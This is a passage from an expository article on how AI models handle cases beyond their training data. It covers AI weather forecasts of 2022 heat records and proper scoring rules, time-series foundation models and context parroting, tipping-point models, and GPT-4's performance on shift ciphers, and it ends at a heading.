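
which is smallest at f = 0.8 × 34 + 0.2 × 41 = 35.4. A perfect model of this kind forecasts 35.4°C every time these conditions occur. If someone then judges it only on the days that reached 41°C, it looks 5.6°C wrong. On the other days it is just 1.4°C too high, but those days don't count.

A test like this rewards bold forecasts whether or not they are justified. Anyone who forecast 41°C every time would have no error on the selected days and would be wrong by 7°C on the other 80% of days. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster can't know in advance which days will be selected, so a score based on those days alone is a poor guide to how far to trust the next forecast.

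HRES, by contrast, is a single physical simulation, so in the example it would give 34°C or 41°C, never the average. Wessel and colleagues show that averaging makes physics-based forecasts look bad too. On the heat records of 2022, HRES had a much smaller error than the mean of ECMWF's own physics-based ensemble, and was warmer in more than 80% of cases.

The point about selection is correct, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES scored better. On days that reached 41°C, a simulation that gives 34°C or 41°C with the correct odds, but otherwise at random, would be exactly right one time in five and 7°C too low the rest of the time. Its root mean square error would be 6.3°C, which is worse than the 5.6°C of the conditional mean. Random scatter unrelated to the outcome increases the expected squared error on any set of days, including days selected by outcome. Such scatter would also put HRES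 above the ensemble mean only about half the time. So HRES must either have been biased towards extremes or have used better information about where records would occur. Its finer grid makes better information a plausible explanation.

Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and ran two other checks. In one, they selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, keeping those in which HRES and an operational version of GraphCast both predicted a record. HRES still had the smaller errors. If both forecasts draw on the same information, a true conditional mean should do better here, because it has the smallest expected squared error in any set of cases chosen beforehand. The result therefore counts against GraphCast, although this check used far fewer cases and HRES starts from a more detailed picture of the atmosphere.

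In the other check, they shifted all of a model's forecasts up or down by varying amounts, which should compensate for a model that is merely too cautious. At each setting they calculated recall (the share of actual records that the model predicted) and precision (the share of predicted records that happened). HRES had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall, and the objection about conditional means doesn't explain this result away.

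### Proper scoring rules

Probability forecasts avoid the dilemma if the score is chosen well. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The Brier score is a simple example. For a forecast probability p, the penalty is (1 - p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is

q(1 - p)² + (1 - q)p² = (p - q)² + q(1 - q)

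Only the term (p - q)² depends on the forecast, and it is zero when p = q. With a 20% chance of 41°C, the expected penalty is 0.16 for a forecast of 20%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.80 for 100%. If only the hot days counted, the penalty would always be (1 - p)², and forecasting 100% every day would score best.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for every possible temperature threshold. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, used it to train FGN, the design behind Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2. Training on CRPS rewards a model for producing an ensemble with the right spread, rather than only the average, which is the best answer under squared error. In the example, about a fifth of the ensemble's members should reach 41°C.

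### Ensemble forecasts of the heat of 2022

Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts from WeatherNext 2 (64 members) and an older Google DeepMind model, WeatherNext Gen (56 members), with those from ECMWF's physics-based model (50 members). The forecasts covered land temperatures in 2022, from 12 hours to five days ahead. A heat record was again a value above the 1979-2017 maximum, this time for the same place, month and hour of the day, so unusually warm nights could count too.

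Weather services rarely issue raw ensemble forecasts, so the team also tested a corrected version of the physics-based ensemble. The correction adjusts the ensemble's average and spread using past errors at each location.

| Ensemble | Reduction in Brier score for records, 72 hours ahead | Records above every member | Actual records per record forecast, 72 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | (baseline) | 39-45% | 1.48 |
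| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9-16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherNext Gen | 21% | 11-21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9-17% | about 0.97 |

The share of records above every member also selects cases by outcome, so an ensemble with a wide enough spread would never miss a record. The corrected ensemble missed as few records as the AI models did, partly because it predicted too many. The other two columns are better evidence because they also take account of predicted records that didn't happen. WeatherNext 2 predicted almost exactly as many records as occurred, whereas the raw physics-based ensemble predicted about a third too few.

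At noon in London on 19 July 2022, for example, the temperature was higher than in any member of the physics-based ensemble forecasts made 36 and 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles, particularly WeatherNext Gen, still gave considerable probability to temperatures close to the observed one.

WeatherNext 2 also kept its advantage as the threshold rose, reducing the Brier score by 23% for temperatures in the hottest tenth of the historical range and by 24% for records. If its forecasts had a cap near the old maximum, its advantage should have shrunk for records.

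The result depends on which data the forecasts are scored against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the analyses from which ECMWF starts its forecasts, which are more detailed than ERA5. The analyses contain 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at 72 hours, but the AI models still had the better score at 84 hours.

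They then scored the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, where WeatherNext 2 reduced the Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. This is probably the fairest test, because both AI models had trained on ECMWF's analyses but neither had trained directly on the station readings. Part of the 24% may therefore reflect how well WeatherNext 2 reproduces local detail in those analyses, especially in mountains, but the AI models were still clearly better.

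### Fairer scores for single forecasts

Two other papers from 2026 looked for a fair way to compare deterministic models. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) turned each single forecast into probabilities before scoring it. For every place, they compared a model's forecasts during 2020 with the weather that followed and worked out which probabilities would have best suited each forecast. The only condition was that a higher forecast could not lower the chance of exceeding any given temperature. For example, if 41°C followed one in five forecasts of 35.4°C, each of those forecasts would become a 20% chance of 41°C. They then scored the probabilities with a version of CRPS that counts only the range beyond the record.

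GraphCast did better than HRES on this measure for every variable, type of monthly record and lead time tested. The training data for this version of GraphCast and the data that defined the records both ended in 2019. GraphCast's forecasts therefore contained useful information about values beyond the local training range, even if the forecasts were too low.

Biegert and colleagues stress that the method measures potential, because it uses the outcomes of the test year to set the probabilities. When they used 2018 and 2019 instead, every model's probability of a record in 2020 was zero, because the method can assign probability only to values in the data used to fit it, and none of those exceeded the old record. Turning GraphCast's forecasts into record warnings would require a conversion method that can itself extrapolate. The comparison also used a coarse grid, with points 1.5 degrees apart,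 which may have removed local detail from HRES.

The closest thing to a reply from the April team is a later paper by Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* They tested operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, along with Microsoft's Aurora, against HRES on the records of 2022. They started all four models from the same ECMWF analyses and scored them against those analyses. The models' miss and false-alarm rates give the following counts for every 100 heat records that occurred, with all lead times combined.

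| Model | Records forecast | Correct | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 152 | 53 | 99 | 47 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Aurora | 38 | 27 | 11 | 73 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

HRES caught the most heat records but also raised by far the most false alarms, 99 in all. Scoring only the cases where a record occurred leaves out these false alarms, and HRES generally came first on that measure, as it had in April. It was not consistently ahead on the measure based on converted probabilities. On a weighted squared error that includes false alarms, it did considerably worse than all the AI models at longer lead times.

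The weighted squared error is also biased, because it penalises false alarms more than equally large misses. Suppose the record is 40°C. The penalty is 1 point if the forecast is 39°C and the temperature reaches 41°C, but 3 points if the forecast is 41°C and the temperature reaches only 39°C. This suits models trained on squared error, but it would be a poor guide for a city that would rather open cooling centres unnecessarily than be unprepared for record heat.

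Biegert and colleagues also measured separately how much information the forecasts contained and how well calibrated they were. All the models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about records, except Pangu-Weather's, which contained less. Most of the difference in scores came from calibration.

The counts suggest that a warm bias contributed to HRES's success on heat records in April. The bias can't be the only reason, because HRES predicted about the right number of cold and wind records in 2022 and generally had the smallest errors on those too.

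### Whether the records lay outside the training data

These scores measure extrapolation only if the records were unlike the training data. Pangu-Weather, FuXi and the version of GraphCast that produced the 2018 forecasts were trained on data up to 2017, which matches the period that Zhang and colleagues used to define records. The version of GraphCast that produced the 2020 forecasts was trained on data up to 2019, so some of the 2020 records may have been no hotter than days in its training data for the same place.

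The developers of GraphCast fine-tuned its operational version on ECMWF analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year 2020. It still underestimated that year's records and did worse than HRES. A lack of similar weather in the training data is therefore unlikely to explain the underestimation, which supports the view that squared-error training causes it.

The ensembles need the same check. Alet and colleagues explain that WeatherNext Gen's forecasts for 2022 come from a model whose fine-tuning data ended before that year. They used 2022 to compare versions of FGN during development, then trained the final research model on data up to and including 2022. Google describes the archive of WeatherNext 2 forecasts, which starts in January 2022, as the output of an operational version of FGN, and gives no training cut-off for the 2022 forecasts. WeatherNext 2 may therefore have trained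 on the test year, which makes WeatherNext Gen's 21% safer evidence than WeatherNext 2's 24%. But both models had trained on the weather of 2018 to 2021, which is not used to define a record.

As with hurricanes, a record for one place or time of year can be ordinary weather for another. A day in March may break the March record and still be cooler than a typical July day in the same place. A model can also apply what it learned in one region to another, as in Sun and colleagues' storm-removal experiment. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because similar storms had occurred in other regions.

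The April results are still worrying for records broken by wide margins, which are a harder test. Even an ideal conditional mean would have larger errors on these records, because they are selected for being furthest above expectations. But HRES's errors grew much less with the margin than the AI models' did, and its advantage was greatest at short lead times, when there is the least uncertainty to average over. Squared-error training doesn't explain either fact well. In May, Zhang and colleagues also cited two studies in which AI models did worse than HRES on the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave.

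Wessel and colleagues did not break their results down by the margin by which records were broken, so many narrowly broken records could mask a failure on the most extreme ones. They say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. They also covered only one year and one variable, temperature, which varies more smoothly than rain or wind. Zhang said in May that an evaluation of AI ensembles was under way.

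The clearest test would be to retrain a model like WeatherNext Gen without the hottest weather worldwide in its training data, then score its probabilities separately for records broken by narrow and wide margins. Wessel and colleagues suggest experiments that remove training data in this way.

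## Forecasting time series from fields absent from training

Forecasting in a new field is harder for a model than forecasting unusual events in a field it trained on, such as a record heatwave for a weather model. A time series is a list of measurements in order of time, such as a shop's daily sales or a patient's heart signal. Forecasting one means predicting the next numbers in a sequence, so a model that has learned how sequences continue in one field might also be useful in another.

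Researchers have tried three ways to forecast time series from fields absent from training. They have used language models trained on text to continue lists of numbers, trained networks on time series from many fields and applied them to new fields, and fine-tuned a model of one physical system to predict another.

### Language models as forecasters

In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023), Gruver, Finzi and colleagues wrote time series as text and had GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA-2 continue them, with no further training. The formatting mattered a lot. GPT-3 splits 42235630 into the tokens 422, 35 and 630, and changing one digit can change all of them. Gruver and colleagues therefore put spaces between the digits, so that each digit became its own token, and dropped the decimal points. They drew about 20 continuations of each series and used the median at each step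 as the forecast.

This method had the lowest or second-lowest average error on each of three benchmark collections, which contain 29 datasets in total, even though the competing models had trained on the series they were forecasting. It also did well on datasets that the language models could not have seen in training.

Gruver and colleagues attribute this to the preference for simple patterns that Goldblum and colleagues found in GPT-3. After 4.2, 8.6, 1.0, 4.2, 8.6, a language model will probably write 1.0, because it tends to repeat sequences. To continue 0.2, 1.6, 3.0, 4.4, it only has to add 1.4. GPT-3 had more trouble when a series combined several patterns. GPT-4 forecast worse than GPT-3, partly because its tokenizer splits numbers less conveniently and probably also because training it as a chat assistant made its probabilities less reliable.

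Other researchers built language models into larger forecasting systems, where a small trained network converts the series into vectors, the language model processes them, and a final layer produces the forecast. Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, took three popular systems of this kind and made three simpler versions of each, one with the language model removed and two with a single small layer in its place. They compared the versions on 13 datasets using two measures of error, for 26 comparisons per system. A simpler version did best in all 26 comparisons for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll. Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes to train on a weather dataset, while its simpler versions took about two.

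These counts make the language models look worse than they were, because each original was compared with three alternatives. If all four versions were equally good, the original would come first in about 6.5 of the 26 comparisons. OneFitsAll came first in 7, so its language model neither helped nor harmed its forecasts. Time-LLM never came first, which the number of alternatives does not explain.

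Tan and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Gruver and colleagues'. The systems Tan and colleagues tested had trained on earlier data from the same source as the test data, so they hardly needed patterns learned elsewhere. However, Time-LLM did no better overall than the version without a language model even when both had only a tenth of the training data.

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, trained forecasters containing GPT-2 on 55 datasets and tested them on seven others, the case where transfer should matter most. When GPT-2's parameters were frozen, the version pretrained on text beat one with random parameters on all seven. But a frozen random network mostly scrambles its input, and removing it gave better forecasts than keeping it. In a fairer test, where GPT-2 also trained on the time series, text pretraining helped on five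 of the seven datasets, and on four of those five it reduced the squared error by less than 10%.

Qiu and colleagues also gave the model a written description of each dataset, and omitting it worsened forecasts most on the unfamiliar datasets. Some of the benefit may therefore come from reading the description, which is what language models are trained to do, rather than from any similarity between text and numbers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence as mixed and warns that removing a language model while also changing other components tests a different system.

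Roger, Legate and colleagues found in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) that text pretraining at least speeds up learning. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to forecast time series, and compared it with the same network trained from random parameters. The randomly initialised network needed 6.8 times as many training steps to reach the same error.

To find out why, Roger and colleagues ran Wikipedia text through the original language model and looked for a weighted sum of its internal activity that traced curves resembling real time series. The curves from 1,920 passages matched 686 different real series, while random tokens produced only 4 matches. They conclude that text pretraining already organises the network around trends and repetition. However, the matches were loose. On new passages, the average squared error was 0.72, on a scale where a flat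 line would score 1. As forecasts, the curves had a 16% lower squared error than repeating the last value, but they did better in only 37% of cases.

### Models trained on many kinds of time series

A time-series foundation model is a large network trained on series from many fields and then applied to new series without further training. Two of the best known, Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, differ in how they turn numbers into inputs.

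The original Chronos rescales a series and gives each value a token, much as Vafa and colleagues did with the positions of planets. Roger and colleagues used a similar method. They subtracted the average of the visible part of the series, divided by its standard deviation, and sorted the results into 1,024 equal bins between -5 and 5. If a shop sells 200 loaves a day on average, with a standard deviation of 40, a day with 240 sales becomes 1.0 and falls in bin 614. A hospital's temperature readings would go through the same steps, so the network receives the shape of each series without its units. Because the bins stop at five standard deviations above the average, this model could never predict sales of more than 400 loaves.

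TimesFM instead cuts the series into patches, which are short runs of consecutive values, and converts each patch into one input vector. With patches of 32 values, a series of 512 values becomes 16 inputs.

Measuring how well these models transfer is difficult because their training data include most of the public benchmarks. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites an audit by Meyer and others of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 models, which found that only about 6% had never appeared in any of the models' training data. Related series can also leak information. For example, a model trained on one city's electricity demand during a heatwave has learned something about demand in a neighbouring city that week. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cautions that the size of both effects in real models is still largely unknown.

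One remedy is to test models on data that did not exist when they were trained. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform where developers must submit forecasts of energy data before the outcomes occur. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) compared 13 forecasting methods on data from 2026, after the release dates they give for all six pretrained models. The table shows the lowest error for each type of method, relative to the error of a simple rule that repeats the last value or the value from one season earlier. The rule's error is measured on the earlier part of each series.

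| Data | Best classical method | Best method trained on that data | Best pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 0.928 | 0.870 | 0.689 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 1.499 | 1.202 | 1.073 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.620 |
| Weather, hourly | 1.191 | 1.093 | 1.043 |
| Air quality, hourly | 1.024 | 0.903 | 0.895 |
| Electricity, hourly | 1.045 | 1.227 | 1.155 |
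| Exchange rates, daily | 2.405 | 2.539 | 2.390 |

The pretrained models clearly beat the classical methods in the first five rows. On electricity, a classical method called Theta came first, but the leading pretrained models were statistically tied with it. On exchange rates, no method was detectably better than repeating an old value, as economists would expect.

Pretrained models compare less favourably with networks trained on the same kind of data. On air quality, the best pretrained model was only about 1% better than N-BEATS, an older network trained on those series. Matching such a network is still useful to someone who lacks the time or data to train one. But the only large advantages over these networks were on Wikipedia page views, which TimesFM's developers describe as the bulk of its training data, on the order of 100 billion data points up to late 2023.

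Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore checked whether familiarity with Wikipedia helped. They ranked the six pretrained models on every series, so that the difficulty of a series affected all of them equally. TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places above Chronos models on Wikipedia data but only 0.09 places above them elsewhere. The effect is small, and TimesFM might suit page views for some other reason. Still, the test makes clear that forecasting new dates is different from forecasting a new field.

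The pretrained models were also overconfident. Their 80% intervals should contain the outcome four times out of five, but on average they contained it less often, and on electricity data only 62% to 69% of the time. Theta's intervals were too wide, containing about 89% of outcomes overall. A hospital deciding how much blood to stock might reasonably prefer Theta to a model with a slightly smaller average error.

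Results can also depend on how far ahead the forecast goes. In one comparison from *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark that keeps adding new data, the pretrained models took most of the top places at 7, 24 and 60 steps. At 72 steps, the classical method ARIMA came second out of 12 on percentage error, and a plain moving average came third.

### Copying from the context

Physical simulations are a cleaner test because researchers can generate new series from known equations. In *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, Zhang and Gilpin (2024) tested foundation models on 135 chaotic systems, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. The models forecast these systems about as well as networks trained on each one, particularly when training data were scarce. Even after their forecasts diverged from the true path, the larger models preserved its general shape and statistics.

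This looks like impressive transfer, but Zhang and Gilpin noticed that Chronos often just found a similar stretch earlier in the series and copied what came next. In a follow-up, *Context parroting* (2025), they turned this into a forecasting method with no training at all:

1. Take the last few values of the series.
2. Find the earlier stretch of the same length that is closest to them, ignoring stretches too near the end.
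3. Copy everything that followed that stretch, and start the copy again if the forecast needs to be longer.

Suppose the series is 10, 14, 19, 15, 11, 8, 12, 17, 13, 9, 11, 14, 18 and the method compares the last three values, 11, 14, 18, with earlier stretches of the same length. The closest is 10, 14, 19, at a distance of √(1² + 0² + 1²) ≈ 1.4. The next closest is 8, 12, 17, at a distance of about 3.7. The forecast is therefore 15, 11, 8, the three values that followed the closest stretch.

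In the series 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 24, the closest stretch that the method may use is 14, 16, 18, which is followed by 20, 22, 24. The method therefore forecasts 20, 22, 24 instead of the obvious 26, 28, 30. Copying can never produce a value that isn't already in the series, so it fails on any steady trend and on any system whose behaviour changes.

On the chaotic systems, though, copying beat every foundation model tested. Zhang and Gilpin measured how long each forecast stayed accurate in Lyapunov times, a unit that adjusts for how quickly errors grow in each system. Copying stayed accurate for 2.15 Lyapunov times, Chronos for 1.68, TimesFM for 1.07 and Time-MoE for 0.92. TimesFM and Time-MoE were trained to minimise squared error, and their forecasts tended to flatten towards the average, as AI weather forecasts do when the outcome is uncertain. Chronos was trained to predict the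 probability of each token, which doesn't reward averaging.

Copying also did well on real data, including heart recordings and electronic circuits, although Moirai, a Salesforce model, had a smaller error than copying on a simulated turbulent flow. Chronos also beat copying when the input series was short, so it must do more than copy, and Zhang and Gilpin point to its ability to continue a local trend. The tests used models older than Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3, so newer ones may do better.

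The copying method works better on a longer series because a close match is more likely. If the system's path fills a shape of dimension d, the distance to the closest match shrinks roughly as L^(-1/d), where L is the length of the series. Halving the error takes 4 times as much data when d is 2 and 32 times as much when d is 5. Earlier researchers had found a similar power law when language models forecast numbers, and Zhang and Gilpin suggest copying as the reason. Transformers trained on text develop components called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Copying of this kind would explain how these models can also forecast physical systems such as a pendulum.

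If this is right, much of what transfers between fields is a procedure rather than knowledge about the world. A model that copies can forecast a heartbeat using only the recording, without having learned anything about hearts. Zhang and Gilpin argue that a model that can't beat copying has arguably failed to learn the system's physics. But beating copying doesn't show that a model has learned the physics, since it could do so by continuing trends.

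### From weather to air pollution and ocean waves

Fine-tuning is less demanding than zero-shot forecasting because the model trains on data from the new field. Microsoft's Aurora has 1.3 billion parameters and first trained on more than a million hours of atmospheric data. *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI forecasts of the South Asian monsoon, lists Aurora's data sources, including ERA5, operational forecasts and climate simulations.

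Microsoft's team fine-tuned Aurora to forecast air pollution, using data from CAMS, the European atmosphere monitoring service. According to *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026), they used detailed analyses from October 2017 to May 2022 and added coarser data from 2003 to 2021. Aurora first learned to forecast a short time ahead, then to stay accurate over many steps. It produces a five-day global pollution forecast in under a minute.

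*A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024) introduced Aurora, which its developers fine-tuned separately for ocean waves, cyclone tracks and high-resolution weather. The paper reports that Aurora outperformed several specialised operational systems across these tasks. Each fine-tuning project took a small team four to eight weeks, including preparing the data, while conventional models typically take several years to develop.

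That is a large practical gain, but the fields are closely related. Wind carries pollution and raises waves, so a model that forecasts wind well has already learned much of what it needs to forecast both. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability* also lists CAMS chemistry data among Aurora's original training data, in which case pollution was not a new field. And beating an operational system doesn't show how much the weather training contributed. Measuring that would require comparing Aurora with the same network trained only on the pollution or wave data.

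### Systems that cross a tipping point

Sometimes the field stays the same but the system's behaviour changes completely. A lake can stay clear for decades as fertiliser runs into it, then turn green within a few years. Scientists call this a tipping point. The slowly changing quantity, here the inflow of fertiliser, is the control parameter, and each lasting pattern of behaviour is a regime.

A small equation shows why a model trained on one regime can fail in another. Suppose x changes at the rate px - x³, where p is the control parameter. If p is negative, x always returns to 0. If p is positive, x moves away from 0 and settles at √p or -√p. Suppose all the training data have p = -1 and x no larger than 0.1. At x = 0.1 the first term is -0.1 and the second is only -0.001, so a model that omits the second term still gets the rate of change right to within 1%. At p = 1 the second term stops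 x at 1, and a model without it predicts that x will grow forever.

*Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* proves that general-purpose networks without suitable built-in structure will usually fail to learn such unseen regimes. But *Context-Informed Neural ODEs Unexpectedly Identify Broken Symmetries* describes networks with no built-in physics that identified the behaviour after a tipping point, having trained only on data from before it. The small equation suggests how this is possible. Larger values of x in the training data would have made the second term easy to detect before p changed sign.

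*Position* (2026), an article on time-series modelling, suggests three approaches: training on simulations of many tipping points, estimating the control parameter from the data and extrapolating it, or building in a separation between slow and fast changes.

In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) developed the approach based on control parameters. "Topological" means that the new regime has a different kind of behaviour, such as oscillation instead of rest, and not just different values. They start from an existing kind of model that trains on many versions of a system at once, each with a different value of the control parameter. The versions share most of the model, but each has its own small set of numbers, called features, that adjusts the shared parameters. After training, the features often track the control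 parameter closely, so researchers can extend them beyond the training range and run the model there. Earlier models usually failed when researchers tried this.

Trede and colleagues found that a control parameter in a real system usually affects one or two mechanisms, whereas a feature can adjust every parameter in the model. Many of these adjustments make no difference within the training range, so training doesn't remove them, and they grow as the feature moves outside that range. The remedy is to penalise unnecessary adjustments during training.

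The existing models also tie where a system comes to rest to how fast it moves towards or away from that point, although the two vary separately in nature. In the small equation with p above zero, the resting point moves as √p, but the speed of return to it grows in proportion to p. A single feature that adjusts all the parameters can't follow both far beyond the training data. Trede and colleagues instead use one feature for position and another for speed, and call this feature splitting.

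They tested both remedies on simulations. The Lorenz system, a simplified model of heated air, settles to rest when heating is moderate and becomes chaotic at a heating value of about 24.74. Models trained only on the resting regime failed at that point without the penalty, but with it they reproduced the chaotic behaviour well beyond the training range. In the Selkov system, which describes a chemical reaction, models with feature splitting trained on a resting regime predicted that the system would start to oscillate and, further on, come to rest again. Giving the older model two ordinary features didn't have the same effect, so the benefit came from separating the features' roles.

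The third problem has no remedy yet, and it leads to the bound on the reliable range. It affects models that move forward in fixed time steps. Suppose a quantity decays at a rate p. Over a step of length Δt, the exact calculation multiplies it by

e^(-pΔt) = 1 - pΔt + ½(pΔt)² - ...

The model's parameters can vary only linearly with the feature, so it can match 1 - pΔt but not the squared term. If Δt is 0.1, that term is 0.005p². With a tolerance of 0.02 error per step, the model is reliable up to p = 2, where the exact multiplier is 0.819 and the model gives 0.8. At p = 5, the exact and model values are 0.607 and 0.5. Halving the time step doubles the range to p = 4.

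For a system with several variables, the multiplier becomes a matrix, J₀ + lJ₁, where l is the feature and the trained model supplies J₀ and J₁. Trede and colleagues' condition is that

½(J₀ - I + lJ₁)²

must be no larger than the chosen tolerance, where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. The useful part is that one can calculate this without any data from the new regime, unlike the held-out error, which covers only the old one.

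This range is only an upper limit. Outside it, the squared term alone is too large, but inside it the model may still fail for other reasons, such as a feature that adjusts the wrong mechanism. Trede and colleagues' main experiments test the remedies, not the bound. The calculation also assumes that the control parameter enters the true equations linearly or in some other single known form. That holds for many textbook systems in physics, chemistry and ecology, but nobody can confirm it for a system whose equations are unknown. The method also needs records of the system at several values of the control parameter, and there may be only one slowly changing record for a lake or an ice sheet approaching its first tipping point.

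## Simple ciphers and the claim that language models only predict text

Forecasting by copying takes no knowledge of the subject. Critics make a similar point about language models, arguing that they only predict which words come next, whatever they appear to do. This largely describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4, but nobody can test the claim until someone works out which tasks a text predictor should get wrong.

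In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started from the training goal of language models, which is next-token prediction, also called autoregression. From this they predicted that accuracy would depend on how common the task is in internet text, how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text and, more weakly, how probable the input is. They expected this even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant because a simple procedure always gives the one right answer.

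### Decoding one word with two shifts

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. To decode a message, the reader moves each letter back the same number of places.

To decode OERNQ with a shift of 13, the reader subtracts 13 from each letter's position in the alphabet. O is the 15th letter, and 15 - 13 = 2, which is B. E is the 5th letter, and 5 - 13 = -8, so the reader adds 26 and gets 18, which is R. R, N and Q become E, A and D, and the word is BREAD. With a shift of 12, BREAD is coded as NDQMP. N is the 14th letter, and 14 - 12 = 2, which is B. D is the 4th letter, and 4 - 12 + 26 = 18, which is R. Q, M and P become E, A and D.

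Anyone who can decode a cipher that shifts each letter by 12 places can decode one that shifts each letter by 13, but the shift of 13 is more common online. It is known as rot-13, and people on internet forums use it to hide puzzle hints from readers who don't want them yet. McCoy and colleagues searched C4, a large public collection of web text, and found rot-13 more than 100 times as often as a shift of 12. Shifts of 1 and 3 are also fairly common, because 1 is the simplest example and Julius Caesar used 3.

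### Why probability affects a task with one right answer

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible answer, up to a constant:

P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

The fit, P(coded text | answer), measures how well an answer matches the code, and the prior, P(answer), measures how likely the answer is as ordinary text. For a perfect decoder, the fit is zero for every answer except the right one, so the prior can't affect the result. A trained network usually gives some wrong answers a nonzero fit, so the prior can influence its output.

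One of the test sentences, written in rot-13, was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" GPT-4 gave the last word as "own", which differs from "owl" by one letter in rot-13 (BJA and BJY). Suppose that, from the context alone, "own" is 1,000 times as probable as "owl". If the network rates the fit to the ciphertext at 0.9 for "owl" and 0.01 for "own", multiplying fit by probability makes "own" about 11 times as likely as "owl". If it rates "own" at 0.0001 instead, "owl" is 9 times as likely. A model can therefore be nearly right about the cipher and still give the wrong word.

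This problem is worse for a rare shift, because the network has trained on few examples of it. Its estimate of the fit is therefore imprecise, and the prior has more influence. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the problem the network learned to solve has this structure, not that the network performs this calculation.

### GPT-4's results in 2023

The probable test sentences came from a news site. To make improbable ones, McCoy and colleagues replaced some words with unlikely words of the same length and then shuffled the word order, which produced sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Each prompt gave the shift and an example.

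GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences in rot-13 and 13% of the improbable ones. On probable sentences it scored 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored below 3% on every shift other than 1, 3 and 13.

The difficulty of the shifts can't explain this. Rot-13 has the advantage that moving the letters in the wrong direction gives the same result. But shifts of 1 and 3 don't have that advantage, and a shift of 2 lies between them.

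Scoring whole sentences makes the effect of improbable answers look larger than scoring individual words would, because one wrong word makes the whole sentence count as wrong. If sentences had 15 words and errors were independent, a sentence score of 51% would correspond to about 96% of words right, and a score of 13% to about 87%.

Some of the wrong answers were unrelated to the input. Given a sentence about a doctor of humanities encoded with a shift of 10, GPT-4 produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Correcting its answers for that shift took 68 single-character changes on average, compared with 3.4 for rot-13. The Bayesian account predicts this, because a model that can't usefully estimate how well possible answers fit the input can rely only on the prior, which is high for famous quotations.

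The same pattern appeared in other tasks:

| Task | What differed | GPT-4, common or probable | GPT-4, rare or improbable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Probability of the answer | 83% | 2% |
| Sort words alphabetically, or in reverse | How common the task is | 80% | 32% |
| Join the first letters of words, or the second letters | How common the task is | 76% | 3% |
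| Compute (9/5)x + 32, or (7/5)x + 31 | How common the task is | 33% | 0% |

The formula (9/5)x + 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so examples of it are all over the internet.

Sorting numbers served as a control. Mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common in web text as mentions of reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order for numbers are about equally common. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order, which suggests that reversing the order makes sorting harder only when the reversed order is rare.

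The probability of the input usually made little difference, as predicted. The clear exception was the task of giving public figures' birthdays, which a model can only learn from its training data.

The tests predicted failures well, but they don't show that next-token prediction causes all of them. In the journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues accept that almost any system that learns from statistics would do better on common tasks. FourCastNet, which was not trained on text, had the same weakness with hurricanes. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) lists the novelty of a task as a rival explanation for such failures. Novelty could explain the failures on rare shifts, but not the gap between 51% and 13%, because the cipher was the same in both cases.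 One would expect a preference for probable sentences from a model of text in particular.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that any of these tasks is impossible. Asking GPT-4 to write out its steps substantially improved its decoding, although common shifts and probable sentences remained easier.

### From o1 to the models of 2026

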